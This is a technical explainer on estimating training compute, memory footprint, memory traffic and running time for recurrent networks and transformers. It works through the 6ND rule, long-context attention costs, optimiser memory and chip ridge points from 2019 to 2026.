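The simplified word model from 2019, whose forward FLOPs per parameter approach 2 for each word as it widens, is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design in which each layer combines the output of the layer below with its own output from the previous word. According to *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (2016), an LSTM layer needs eight matrix multiplications per word, four for each of these inputs. In a layer that is h units wide, each matrix has h² parameters, which explains the 8h² per layer in the model's parameter count. With l layers and a vocabulary of v words, that count is

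p = 8h²l + 2hv

Every parameter outside the word table costs two FLOPs per word, so for a sample of q words

forward FLOPs = q(16h²l + 2hv)

Dividing FLOPs by parameters and simplifying leads to

forward FLOPs per parameter = q · (2 − v/(4hl + v))

The fraction v/(4hl + v) is half of the vocabulary's share of all parameters, including those in the word table, the output layer and the hidden layers. As this fraction shrinks, the ratio approaches 2q. The backward pass raises the constant to 6q for training.

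The ratio settles at a smaller model size when the vocabulary is smaller. In a two-layer model with a 10,000-word vocabulary, it comes within 5% of its limit at a width of about 11,000, when the model has 2.2 billion parameters. In a character-level model with a vocabulary of, say, 100, it gets equally close at 225,000 parameters.

The derivation counts only matrix multiplication, but the full formula that Baidu Research prints as an example of Catamount's output shows that the omitted operations add little. For a subbatch of b samples, each LSTM layer of width h takes 16h²b FLOPs per word in the forward pass and 32h²b in the backward pass, or six per parameter for each sample. Operations on single activations add 70hb, and adding up the changes due to each parameter takes another 8h². At a width of 1,000 and a subbatch of 128, each of these additions is less than 0.2% of the total.

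### The constants measured in 2019

The profiles matched the algebra. In all five applications, FLOPs grew linearly with the number of parameters once a model had more than 30 to 100 million of them. The table gives the constants for one training sample. To test these constants, the last two columns compare constant × parameters × subbatch with the researchers' detailed estimate for the models that would reach the 2019 accuracy targets.

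| Application | FLOPs per parameter | Divided by 6 | Trillion FLOPs per step, from the constant | Trillion FLOPs per step, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 149 | 25 | 270 | 499 |
| Predicting words | 481 | 80 | 1,465 | 1,444 |
| Speech recognition | 775 | 129 | 72 | 72 |
| Predicting characters | 900 | 150 | 12,614 | 12,618 |
| Image classification | 1,111 | 185 | 26 | 28 |

Dividing a model's constant by six gives the number of times the network applies each parameter to one sample. For the character model, this is 150, the number of characters for which the researchers unrolled it. The word model's constant is consistent with samples of 80 words. The speech network runs for 300 steps but applies each parameter only 129 times on average, probably because it merges neighbouring steps between its lower and upper layers. A ResNet's constant is high because it applies each filter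 at many positions in a picture.

The constant comes within about 7% of the detailed estimate in four of the five applications, but gives little more than half of it for translation. Longer sentences in the detailed projection would explain the gap, since the constant rises in proportion to sample length. Anyone reusing the figure of 149 would need to know what length it assumes.

### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

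A transformer processes all the tokens of a training sample at once and a recurrent network processes them one at a time, but both do the same amount of arithmetic per parameter. The character model's 900 FLOPs per parameter for 150 characters work out to six per character, which matches the six FLOPs per parameter per token in C = 6ND.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six in training compute from a single matrix. Multiplying n tokens by a matrix with P rows and M columns takes 2nPM FLOPs in the forward pass, and the backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. The total is 6nPM FLOPs, or six per parameter per token, because the matrix has PM parameters.

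Researchers often rely on the rule without measuring anything. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), for instance, uses the factor of six for language models and turns to PyTorch's counter only for models that handle both images and text. But the rule has known gaps. As *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it neglects part of the cost of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from other tokens, and it treats all designs as alike. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses a fuller formula:

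training FLOPs per token = 6 · (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 · L · D · S

The embedding parameters make up the table that converts tokens into numbers. L is the number of layers, D is the width of the attention mechanism (usually equal to the model's width), and S is the number of tokens in the context. Subtracting the embedding parameters changes the count only slightly in most large models. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the table holds about 0.5 billion parameters, or 7% of the total.

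### A case in which long context breaks the rule

The term 12LDS comes from attention, which compares tokens with one another. In each layer, comparing a token with S others takes 2DS FLOPs, and combining the information from them takes another 2DS. The backward pass adds 8DS, for a total of 12DS per layer. These operations multiply activations by other activations, not by parameters, so a FLOP count based on parameters misses them.

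*SQuad* (2026) built single attention blocks from three video-generation models and ran DeepSpeed's profiler on each at ten sizes. All thirty FLOP counts were within 0.4% of those given by the forward-pass version of the formula. Since the profiler also calculates FLOPs from array dimensions, this confirms the formula's algebra but doesn't show how a chip would behave.

For language models, the term is usually too high by a factor of two. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so *KEEP-Bench* (2026) counts S(S+1)/2 pairs in a context of S tokens rather than S². Software that skips the unused pairs halves this computation.

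Suppose a developer trains a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. A standard transformer layer has about 16D² parameters, so the model has 69 billion, leaving the vocabulary aside. The rule gives 412 billion FLOPs per token at any context length. With attention included, at half the full term, the cost looks like this:

| Context length (tokens) | Attention, billion FLOPs per token | Total, billion FLOPs per token | Total ÷ rule |
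|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 26 | 438 | 1.06 |
| 131,072 | 412 | 825 | 2.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 3,299 | 3,711 | 9.0 |

For training at a context of a million tokens, the rule gives one ninth of the arithmetic required. The error over a complete training run can be modest, because it depends on how much of the text the model trains on at that length. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens at a context of 8,192 and then on 100 billion at a million, the rule gives 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the full formula gives 6.9 × 10^24, so the rule's estimate is 10% too low. The long-context stage accounts for 0.7% of the tokens and 5% of the arithmetic.

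Attention's share of computation depends on model width as much as on sequence length. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of attention FLOPs to other FLOPs as S/8D, where S is sequence length and D is width, counting all pairs of tokens. *Computation vs. Communication Scaling for Future Transformers on Future Hardware* (Pati, Aga and colleagues, 2023) lists the dimensions of eight language models. From BERT in 2018 to PaLM in 2022, width grew from about 1,000 to 18,000, while samples lengthened only from 512 tokens to about 2,000. By this formula, attention fell from 6% to 1.4% of other FLOPs, so the rule that leaves it out was becoming more accurate. Contexts of a hundred thousand tokens or more have since reversed this trend.

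At a given context length, attention takes up a larger share of computation in small test models than in large ones. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives that the context length at which attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model is proportional to width. At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 50% to the arithmetic of a model that is 1,024 wide and 6% to that of one eight times wider. A forecaster who scales up the narrow model's FLOPs per parameter will therefore overestimate the wide model's computation. Fitting attention separately from the rest of the computation gives a better forecast.

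Some designs process far fewer pairs of tokens by using a sliding window, in which each token attends to only a fixed number of earlier ones. By the formula in *KEEP-Bench*, a window of 4,096 tokens reduces the number of pairs in a million-token context 128-fold. Long-context forecasts therefore depend on the kind of attention a future model will use, which cannot be determined from its parameter count.

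### Active parameters and recomputed activations

In a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate of six training FLOPs per parameter per token applies only to active parameters. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that Mixtral 8×7B, an openly available model, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active. Training it therefore takes about 77 billion FLOPs per token. Using the total parameter count would give 280 billion, about 3.6 times as many.

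Recomputation has the opposite effect, because it makes the chip do more arithmetic than the rule predicts. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software can discard most of them and recalculate them when it needs them. Recalculating everything amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the chip's work by a third, from six to eight FLOPs per parameter per token.

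Recomputing activations does not count towards algorithmic FLOPs, so it lengthens the run but leaves C = 6ND unchanged. Forecasters usually account for lost time through utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into algorithmic FLOPs. A utilisation figure taken from a run that recomputed its activations already includes this loss, so adding a third to the FLOP count for recomputation would count it twice.

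### How the memory footprint grows

Hestness and colleagues found the footprint, the peak memory use during a step, by following the compute graph one operation at a time. They allocated memory for each operation's output, then freed every input that no remaining operation would use, and recorded the highest total.

A small network shows how the peak arises. It has four layers, each with a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 four-byte parameters, so the parameters take 16 MB. Each array of activations takes 1 MB with a subbatch of 250 samples and 10 MB with a subbatch of 2,500. The backward pass starts at layer 4 and produces a gradient for each matrix, an array of the same size that holds the effect of each parameter on the error. Counting only these arrays, and keeping all gradients until the end of the step, memory holds:

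| Moment | Subbatch of 250 | Subbatch of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of forward pass | 21 MB | 66 MB |
| Backward through layer 4 | 26 MB | **80 MB** |
| Backward through layer 3 | 29 MB | 74 MB |
| Backward through layer 2 | 32 MB | 68 MB |
| Backward through layer 1 | **34 MB** | 52 MB |

Memory use peaks at the end with the small subbatch, when all the gradients are stored, and at the start of the backward pass with the large one, when nearly all the activations are still in memory. The order of operations also affects the peak. If the computer updates each matrix as soon as its gradient is ready and then frees the gradient, the small subbatch needs only 26 MB.

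In a large model at a fixed subbatch, the parameters outweigh the activations, because parameters grow with the square of the width and each array of activations only with the width. Parameters also stay in memory throughout, while the computer reuses the space that activations occupied. The footprint therefore approaches a straight line:

footprint = δ · p

Hestness and colleagues found that this fits well above about 500 million parameters. They measured constants δ of roughly 10 to 43 bytes per parameter. For their projections, however, they used the more detailed calculation through the graph, which makes it possible to check the simple rule:

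| Application | Bytes per parameter | Parameters | Footprint by the rule | Detailed footprint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 11.94 | 23.8 billion | 284 GB | 272 GB | +4% |
| Predicting characters | 12.47 | 146 billion | 1,821 GB | 1,703 GB | +7% |
| Translation | 10.32 | 18.9 billion | 195 GB | 185 GB | +5% |
| Speech recognition | 32.94 | 727 million | 24 GB | 30 GB | −20% |
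| Image classification | 42.57 | 732 million | 31 GB | 34 GB | −8% |

The rule slightly overestimates memory for the three text models and underestimates it for speech and images. The projected speech and image models are barely past the size at which the straight line begins, so activations still take up much of their memory. For a model of that size, the detailed calculation is worth doing.

Both columns are calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers could compare the detailed method with TensorFlow's figures only until a model filled 80% of a 12 GB GPU. Beyond that, TensorFlow moved data to the computer's main memory and stopped counting it. At 12 bytes per parameter, 80% of 12 GB holds about 800 million parameters, and the projected word model is 30 times larger.

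### Training memory of a transformer, item by item

*A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) divides training memory into parameters, gradients, optimiser state and activations. The optimiser state is the set of numbers that the update rule carries from one step to the next. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two of these numbers for every parameter: running averages of its gradient and of the gradient's square.

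Their size in bytes depends on the number format. Most training now uses 16-bit formats such as BF16, at two bytes per number, for matrix multiplications. Developers often also keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters, at four bytes each, because rounding in a 16-bit format can erase small updates. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) describes 18 bytes per parameter as typical, with the gradients also in 32 bits. *10Cache* (2025) assumes 16-bit gradients, which brings the total to 16 bytes. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives 12 bytes as the minimum with Adam, without the 32-bit copy.

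A newer optimiser, Muon, needs less memory because it keeps only one running average. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) calculates 27 GB of optimiser state with Adam and 13.5 GB with Muon, both at two bytes per number. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a method that uses even less memory by applying each gradient as soon as it is ready, as in the four-layer example, and never storing the full set of gradients.

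| Recipe | Parameters | 32-bit copy | Gradients | Optimiser state | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 1,260 GB |
| Adam, 16-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Adam, no 32-bit copy | 2 | – | 2 | 8 | 12 | 840 GB |
| Muon, all 16-bit | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 420 GB |
| Muon, gradients applied at once | 2 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 280 GB |

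*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports a direct measurement of one of these totals, for Adam without a 32-bit copy. Removing 5.9 million trainable parameters reduced peak memory by 0.07 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. Because the memory figure is rounded, the total could also be 11 or 12.5 bytes, but 16 bytes would have given a reduction of 0.09 GB.

The 2019 text models also came to about 12 bytes per parameter, but the match is a coincidence. Their 12 bytes would hold three 32-bit numbers, while the modern 12 hold two 16-bit numbers and two 32-bit ones. The number of bytes per parameter depends on the optimiser and number format, which developers can change from one model to the next. Its 4.5-fold range is far larger than the error of the straight-line rule, so a forecast several years ahead should use a range of values for it.

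The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs is its total parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, Mixtral needs 560 GB. Counting only its active parameters would give 155 GB.

The memory needed for activations grows with the number of tokens processed at once. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a transformer layer produces about 20 arrays as wide as the model for each token. Storing them all in BF16 takes 40 · D · L bytes per token, where D is the model's width and L is the number of layers. For the 69-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, that is 21 MB per token, or 84 TB for a batch of 4 million tokens. Everything else takes 12 bytes per parameter, or only 0.8 TB.

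Recomputation greatly reduces activation memory. If the software keeps only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest, it stores one array per layer instead of 20, and the same batch needs about 4.2 TB. It can save more by keeping one array for every few layers, as *MegaTrain* does. Without recomputation, activations take more memory than the rest of training once the computer handles more than about 39,000 tokens at a time. Keeping one array per layer raises that threshold to about 790,000 tokens. Because the balance depends on batch size, measurements can seem to conflict. *10Cache* found that parameters, gradients and optimiser state took much more memory than activations in three small models, while *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* says that activations can fill nearly all the memory when batches are large.

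Longer contexts increase memory less than arithmetic. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the context length, but current software processes the pairs in blocks and never stores them all. Activation memory per token therefore stays the same, even when arithmetic per token has grown ninefold. A million-token sequence still needs 22 TB of activations in the 69-billion-parameter model, or 1.1 TB if the software keeps only one array per layer.

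Real memory usage exceeds the sum of the four items. Operations need working space, which *MegaTrain* treats as a constant because it is hard to predict. The scores that a model gives to every word in its vocabulary can also take up a lot of memory. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 words, one array of 32-bit scores takes 4.2 GB. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* warns that when memory is nearly full, the free space breaks up into pieces too small to use. Even a measured peak may be too low, depending on what the tool counts. *Auto-Research Arena* records the memory PyTorch has allocated to arrays, but not the space it has reserved and not yet filled.

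## Memory traffic, operational intensity and running time on one accelerator

The memory footprint determines whether a training step fits on an accelerator. How long the step takes depends on its FLOPs and its memory traffic, which is the number of bytes the chip reads and writes during the step. The FLOPs follow from the constants per parameter, but the traffic needs a separate formula because it isn't simply proportional to the subbatch size.

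### The traffic formula

The chip reads the parameters in the forward pass, reads them again in the backward pass and rewrites them in the update. It does this whether the subbatch has one sample or a thousand. Activations also pass through memory a fixed number of times, but every sample has its own set, and each array of them is as wide as the layer that produced it. With a fixed number of layers, parameters grow with the square of the width, so the width grows with the square root of the parameter count p. For a subbatch of b samples, Hestness and colleagues therefore wrote

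memory traffic = λp + μb√p

where λ and μ are constants for each application. The square root overestimates the width of a model with a large vocabulary until its layers outgrow its word table.

If a model grows a hundredfold and the subbatch stays the same, parameter traffic grows a hundredfold but activation traffic only tenfold. So in very large models, nearly all the traffic comes from parameters. For the word model projected in 2019, with 23.8 billion parameters and a subbatch of 128, the formula gives 41.8 TB of parameter traffic and 0.6 TB of activation traffic per step. The total is 2% above the researchers' detailed estimate of 41.5 TB.

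### The intensity of one matrix multiplication

Operational intensity, the number of FLOPs per byte of traffic, is easiest to derive for a single layer. The layer multiplies b rows of activations by a square matrix that is √p wide and contains p parameters. This takes 2bp FLOPs. The chip reads p parameters and b√p inputs and writes b√p outputs, at four bytes each, so

intensity = 2bp ÷ (4p + 8b√p) = b√p ÷ (2√p + 4b)

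If only the width grows, the intensity approaches b/2. If only the subbatch grows, it approaches √p/4. Increasing one without the other soon stops helping:

| Subbatch | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 | Width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 128 | 51 | 62 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 168 | 425 | 502 |
| 100,000 | 249 | 2,381 | 16,667 |

With 32 samples, making the layer a hundred times wider raises the intensity only from 15 to 16 FLOP per byte, because the chip reads more parameters but still uses each one 32 times.

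Hestness and colleagues found that the intensity of a whole training step, which contains thousands of operations, has the same form with different constants. The table gives their fitted constants and compares the fitted intensity with the ratio of FLOPs to bytes in their detailed projections.

| Application | λ | μ | Fitted intensity | Subbatch | From the formula | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
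| Predicting words | 1,755 | 30,784 | b√p ÷ (3.65√p + 64b) | 128 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Predicting characters | 3,510 | 102,980 | b√p ÷ (3.9√p + 114b) | 96 | 24 | 26 |
| Translation | 533 | 22,653 | b√p ÷ (3.6√p + 151b) | 96 | 26 | 27 |
| Speech recognition | 3,100 | 162,750 | b√p ÷ (4.0√p + 210b) | 128 | 26 | 26 |
| Image classification | 66.7 | 268,862 | b√p ÷ (0.06√p + 242b) | 32 | 92 | 70 |

For the word model, √p is about 154,000, so the formula gives 34.6 FLOP per byte. Dividing the projected 1,444 trillion FLOPs by 41.5 TB gives 34.8.

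In the translation row, the fitted constants give just over half of the detailed estimates for both FLOPs and memory traffic (10 TB against 18 TB for traffic). These errors cancel in the ratio, so a correct intensity does not mean that the running time will be correct. For images, the formula gives 0.28 TB of traffic against a detailed estimate of 0.4 TB, which makes the intensity look too high.

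### Why recurrent networks reread their parameters

Excluding activations, a training step moves 1,755 bytes per parameter in the word model and 67 in the image model, even though the image model does more than twice as much arithmetic per parameter for each sample.

This is because a recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, and the computation for each word depends on the result from the word before. The chip can't combine the 80 words of a sample into one multiplication, so it runs a separate multiplication for each word and reads the parameters again each time.

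Dividing the word model's 1,755 bytes by 80 words gives 22 bytes per parameter for each word. The same calculation gives 23 bytes for the character model and 24 for the speech model. Six transfers of four-byte numbers would account for 24 bytes. The chip would read the parameter in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, write the gradient for that word, then read this gradient and the running total and write the new total.

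A convolutional network applies a small filter at many positions in an image. All the positions are available at once, so one operation can read the filter and apply it at every position. The whole step needs only about 17 transfers per parameter, even though the network applies each parameter about 185 times to every image.

This changes how many samples a chip needs to stay busy. The 2019 target chip's ridge point, at its achievable speeds, is 19.9 FLOP per byte. By the fitted formulas, the recurrent models need 73 to 94 samples to reach it, while the image model needs only two. But at 732 million parameters, the image model's intensity can't exceed about 112 FLOP per byte however many pictures the chip processes, because activations dominate its traffic.

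Memory traffic is counted without modeling caches, as if no parameter stayed on the chip from one word to the next. This is reasonable for the large language models, since the word model's parameters take up 95 GB and the target chip has 6 MB of cache.

### Transformers process the whole sequence together

During training, the text is already known. A transformer therefore doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next, and each layer multiplies all the tokens of all the samples by its parameters in a single operation. The quantity that matters is n, the number of samples times the sequence length. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes, a square matrix of width w gives

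intensity = nw ÷ (w + 2n)

When n is small compared with the width, this is almost exactly n. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* therefore gives the rule that arithmetic limits the multiplication if the chip handles more tokens than its ridge point, which is 240 for Google's TPU v5e and just under 300 for Nvidia's H100. The tokens can come from one sequence or several. In the textbook's example, 128 GPUs share a batch of 512 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, which leaves 16,384 tokens per GPU, far above the ridge point.

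The 2019 word model processed 10,240 words per step (128 samples of 80 words), but it handled them one position at a time, so its operational intensity was that of a subbatch of 128.

The rule is less accurate for narrow layers, where activations add noticeably to the traffic. The full formula gives a minimum of about 320 tokens for an H100 at a width of 8,192 and about 700 at a width of 1,024. A small transformer can therefore have a memory bottleneck in tests where a wider model would not.

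A rough count for a whole training step shows how the traffic formula carries over. Take the 69-billion-parameter transformer with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained in 16-bit numbers with the Adam optimiser and no 32-bit copy of the parameters. For each parameter, the chip moves:

- 2 bytes to read it in the forward pass, and 2 more in the backward pass
- 2 bytes to write its gradient
- 12 bytes to read the gradient, the parameter and the optimiser state for the update
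- 10 bytes to write the new parameter and optimiser state

That makes λ = 28 bytes, regardless of sequence length. Each layer also produces about 20 activation arrays. If each passes through memory five times, they add 105 MB per token.

With 16,384 tokens, the parameters account for 1.9 TB of traffic and the activations for 1.7 TB. The step takes 6.8 × 10^15 FLOPs, excluding attention, so its intensity is about 1,850 FLOP per byte, six times the H100's ridge point. By the same count, the whole step reaches the ridge point at about 1,500 tokens. A single matrix multiplication reaches it at 320 tokens because its traffic doesn't include that of the update.

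Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens because each expert, one of the model's parallel blocks, receives only some of them. If a chip holds all the experts and each token uses one in thirty of them, 16,384 tokens give each expert an average of 546, which is enough on an H100. With 4,096 tokens, each expert gets an average of 137, and most of the time the chip spends on these layers goes to waiting for parameters. Serving a model makes this problem worse because the model generates each text one token at a time.

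### Estimating the running time

With the achievable speeds that Hestness and colleagues assumed, the roofline estimate becomes

running time = the larger of FLOPs ÷ (80% of peak FLOP/s) and bytes ÷ (70% of peak bandwidth)

For one step of the word model on the 2019 target chip:

arithmetic: 1,444 trillion ÷ (0.8 × 15.67 trillion per second) = 115 seconds

data: 41.5 TB ÷ (0.7 × 0.898 TB per second) = 66 seconds

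The step takes an estimated 115 seconds and is limited by arithmetic. This estimate is the larger of the arithmetic and data-movement times, so it assumes that the chip fully overlaps the two. With no overlap, the step would take their sum, 181 seconds. As How To Scale Your Model points out, the sum can never be more than twice the larger time, so incomplete overlap can make the roofline estimate wrong by at most a factor of two.

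The 2019 paper projects that one epoch, a single pass through the training data, would take 31,000 days for the word model, or 84 years on one chip. That is about three times what the amount of text requires, since 77 billion words at six FLOPs per parameter come to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which the chip would finish in about 10,000 days. The longer figure implies that a sample contains only about 26 words, while the FLOPs per step imply 80. Padding could explain the difference, since software often fills up short sentences to match the longest one and then processes the filler too.

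The assumption of 80% still suits large matrix multiplications. How To Scale Your Model reports 80–85% of peak on the H100 and its successor, the B200, and close to 95% on TPUs. But according to Patel and Singh, AMD's MI300X reached only about 620 of its advertised 1,307 TFLOP/s in an independent test, a shortfall they attribute to immature software. They also report that FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention program, achieved about 35% of the H100's peak. Because attention accounts for much of the arithmetic at long contexts, a forecast for them should use a separate efficiency for attention.

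*Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (Patwari, Sirasao and Das, 2025), from the chip company AMD, estimates how long a language model takes to read its input. Its formula has the same structure as the 2019 one, but it uses separate arithmetic and memory efficiencies for every type of operation and adds the time needed to start each operation. A forecaster can measure these efficiencies in short tests without running the whole model, but has to guess them for a chip that doesn't exist yet.

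### Choosing the subbatch

A larger subbatch raises operational intensity but needs more memory for activations. Hestness and colleagues compared three ways to choose the subbatch size for their word model.

One option was to enlarge the subbatch until the step's operational intensity nearly stopped rising. This gets the most computation from each byte of memory traffic, but it often takes 5 to 20 times as much memory as a small subbatch. For the projected word model, the fitted formula for intensity reaches half of its upper limit only at a subbatch of about 8,800 samples. Raising intensity beyond the ridge point is also of little use, because computation rather than memory bandwidth then limits the speed of the step.

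Another option was to stop where the operational intensity of the whole step equals the ridge point. This should be ideal by the simple roofline formula, but it lost 40% of the throughput in the researchers' model.

The loss comes from averaging. As MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* explains, operations that handle activations one by one, such as activation functions, do little arithmetic for each byte, while the intensity of a matrix multiplication grows with its size. Suppose a step requires 12.5 trillion FLOPs and 629 GB of traffic. On the target chip, each takes one second at achievable speeds, so the roofline estimate is one second. But the work might divide like this:

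| Operations | FLOPs | Traffic | Time for arithmetic | Time for data | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 12.0 trillion | 200 GB | 0.96 s | 0.32 s | 0.96 s |
| All others | 0.5 trillion | 429 GB | 0.04 s | 0.68 s | 0.68 s |
| Whole step | 12.5 trillion | 629 GB | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 1.64 s |

If the chip runs the operations one after another, it wastes bandwidth during the matrix multiplications and arithmetic capacity during the other operations. The step then takes 1.64 seconds, a loss of 39%.

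The researchers therefore chose the smallest subbatch that minimises the time per sample. With this subbatch, the word model reached 79% of peak arithmetic speed, close to the 80% they considered possible, and its footprint stayed small. They reported that for recurrent networks the chosen subbatch is about 1.5 times the size at which the whole step reaches the ridge point. By the fitted formulas, the subbatches in their table are 1.2 to 1.7 times the ridge-point size. A forecaster without a detailed model of the operations can use 1.5 as a rough multiplier, but only for recurrent networks.

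### The correction for limited on-chip cache

When a matrix is too large for the cache, the chip computes the result in rectangular tiles and loads the same inputs again for different tiles, which the traffic formula leaves out. For a tile with m rows and k columns, and 16-bit numbers, How To Scale Your Model derives

intensity ≈ mk ÷ (m + k)

A tile of 256 × 256 gives 128 FLOP per byte, no matter how large the matrices are. Doubling both sides of the tile doubles the intensity but takes four times as much space on the chip.

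Hestness and colleagues added this rereading to a revised word model. They had shrunk the input to its output layer and enlarged its vocabulary, and together these changes cut the estimated step from 115 seconds to 9.89. Without the cache correction, the revised model would take 2,707 days per epoch on one chip, at 80% utilisation. With it, the time rises to 4,671 days and utilisation falls to 46%. (The paper's table prints 4,071 days, but only 4,671 agrees with the utilisation and with the researchers' later calculations.)

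In tests on real hardware, the correction reduced the largest prediction error from 42% to 15%, but the corrected estimate was still optimistic. The simple roofline can therefore underestimate a large recurrent network's running time by a factor of 1.7, even when its FLOP and byte counts are correct.

The researchers concluded that chips for such networks should have larger caches, and expected rereading to fall in inverse proportion to cache size. This holds when a tile covers the whole subbatch, because all the extra cache can then be used to make the tile longer. With square tiles, halving the traffic takes four times the cache.

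### Ridge points from 2019 to 2026

A workload's intensity is the same on every chip, but the minimum intensity needed to reach peak compute throughput, called the ridge point, varies between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* links to a database of more than 180 accelerators where forecasters can look up the specifications needed to calculate ridge points.

Stating the number format is essential because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers also take fewer bytes, which raises the workload's intensity. The last column accounts for this by giving the number of tokens (or samples, for a recurrent network) that a very wide matrix multiplication needs to reach the ridge point, assuming all its numbers use the stated format.

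| Chip | Format | Peak TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | Ridge point, FLOP per byte | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 target chip | 32-bit | 15.67 | 0.898 | 17 | 35 |
| V100, matrix units | 16-bit | 126 | 0.9 | 140 | 140 |
| A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | 296 | 296 |
| H200 | 16-bit | 990 | 4.8 | 206 | 206 |
| TPU v7 (2025) | 8-bit | 4,614 | 7.37 | 626 | 313 |
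| GB200, per GPU | 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 313 | 313 |
| GB200, per GPU | 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 625 | 313 |
| GB200, per GPU | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8 | 1,250 | 313 |
| Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin (2026) | 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 | 456 |
| TPU 8t (2026) | 4-bit | 12,600 | 6.53 | 1,930 | 483 |
| TPU 8i (2026) | 4-bit | 10,100 | 8.60 | 1,174 | 294 |

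All the speeds are for dense matrices. Patel and Singh warn that manufacturers often advertise a figure about twice as high, which a chip reaches only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern. For example, Nvidia lists 10,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats for a GB200 unit with two GPUs, or 5,000 per GPU, but the research firm SemiAnalysis gives the dense speed as 2,500 per GPU. Using the advertised figure would double the ridge point and halve the estimated time for arithmetic.

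The ridge point has increased about a hundredfold since the 2019 target chip, but the number of tokens needed has increased only about thirteenfold. Much of the increase came from changing the number format on the same generation of chip. The V100's matrix units calculate eight times as fast in 16 bits as its ordinary units do in 32 bits, with the same memory.

With 32-bit numbers, each step of the 2019 word model takes 115 seconds of arithmetic and 66 seconds of data movement. With 16-bit numbers and the matrix units, arithmetic would take 14 seconds and data movement 33. Data movement would then determine the step time, so the step would become 3.5 times faster instead of eight times. On an H100, the step would need 1.8 seconds of arithmetic and 8.8 seconds of data movement, so the chip would use only about a sixth of its peak speed. The model's operational intensity is too low for every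 chip in the table except the one the researchers planned it for.

Ridge points do not always rise. The H200 has a lower ridge point than the H100 because Nvidia gave it faster memory but the same arithmetic speed. Google designed the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for serving. ServeTheHome reports that the 8i has eight stacks of memory, compared with six on the 8t, because serving needs more memory for the same amount of arithmetic.

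Bandwidth growth is also hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI estimated from data up to 2023 that the memory bandwidth of machine-learning chips doubled about every four years. Extending that trend from the H100 in 2022 would give 6.7 TB per second in 2026, but Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, has 19.2 TB per second.

A shorter number format reduces the number of tokens needed to keep a chip busy only if it speeds up memory transfers more than arithmetic. Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) presents 4-bit numbers as a way to overcome memory bottlenecks, and halving the length of the numbers does halve the time needed to move them. But if the chip also calculates twice as fast, as the GB200 does with each shorter format, it still needs the same number of tokens. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that storing only the parameters in 8 bits while still calculating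 in 16 reduces the threshold on a TPU v5e from 240 tokens to 120.

Rubin's figures differ by format because Nvidia did not speed up all formats equally. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's arithmetic throughput at about 3.5 times the GB200's in 4 and 8 bits and 1.6 times in 16 bits. According to Nvidia's specifications, its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the GB200's. Bandwidth has therefore grown more than arithmetic throughput in 16-bit formats and less in 8-bit formats.

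Consider a layer with a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 parameters in 8-bit numbers that receives 350 tokens. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model would receive about that many if its chip handled 10,500 tokens and each token used one expert in thirty. At peak speeds, the forward pass through this layer takes:

| Chip | Time for arithmetic | Time for data | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, per GPU | 9.4 µs | 9.1 µs | Arithmetic |
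| Rubin | 2.7 µs | 3.8 µs | Memory |

Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, but this layer runs only 2.5 times as fast. Dividing the layer's GB200 running time by 3.5 would give a forecast of 2.7 microseconds, which is 29% too low.

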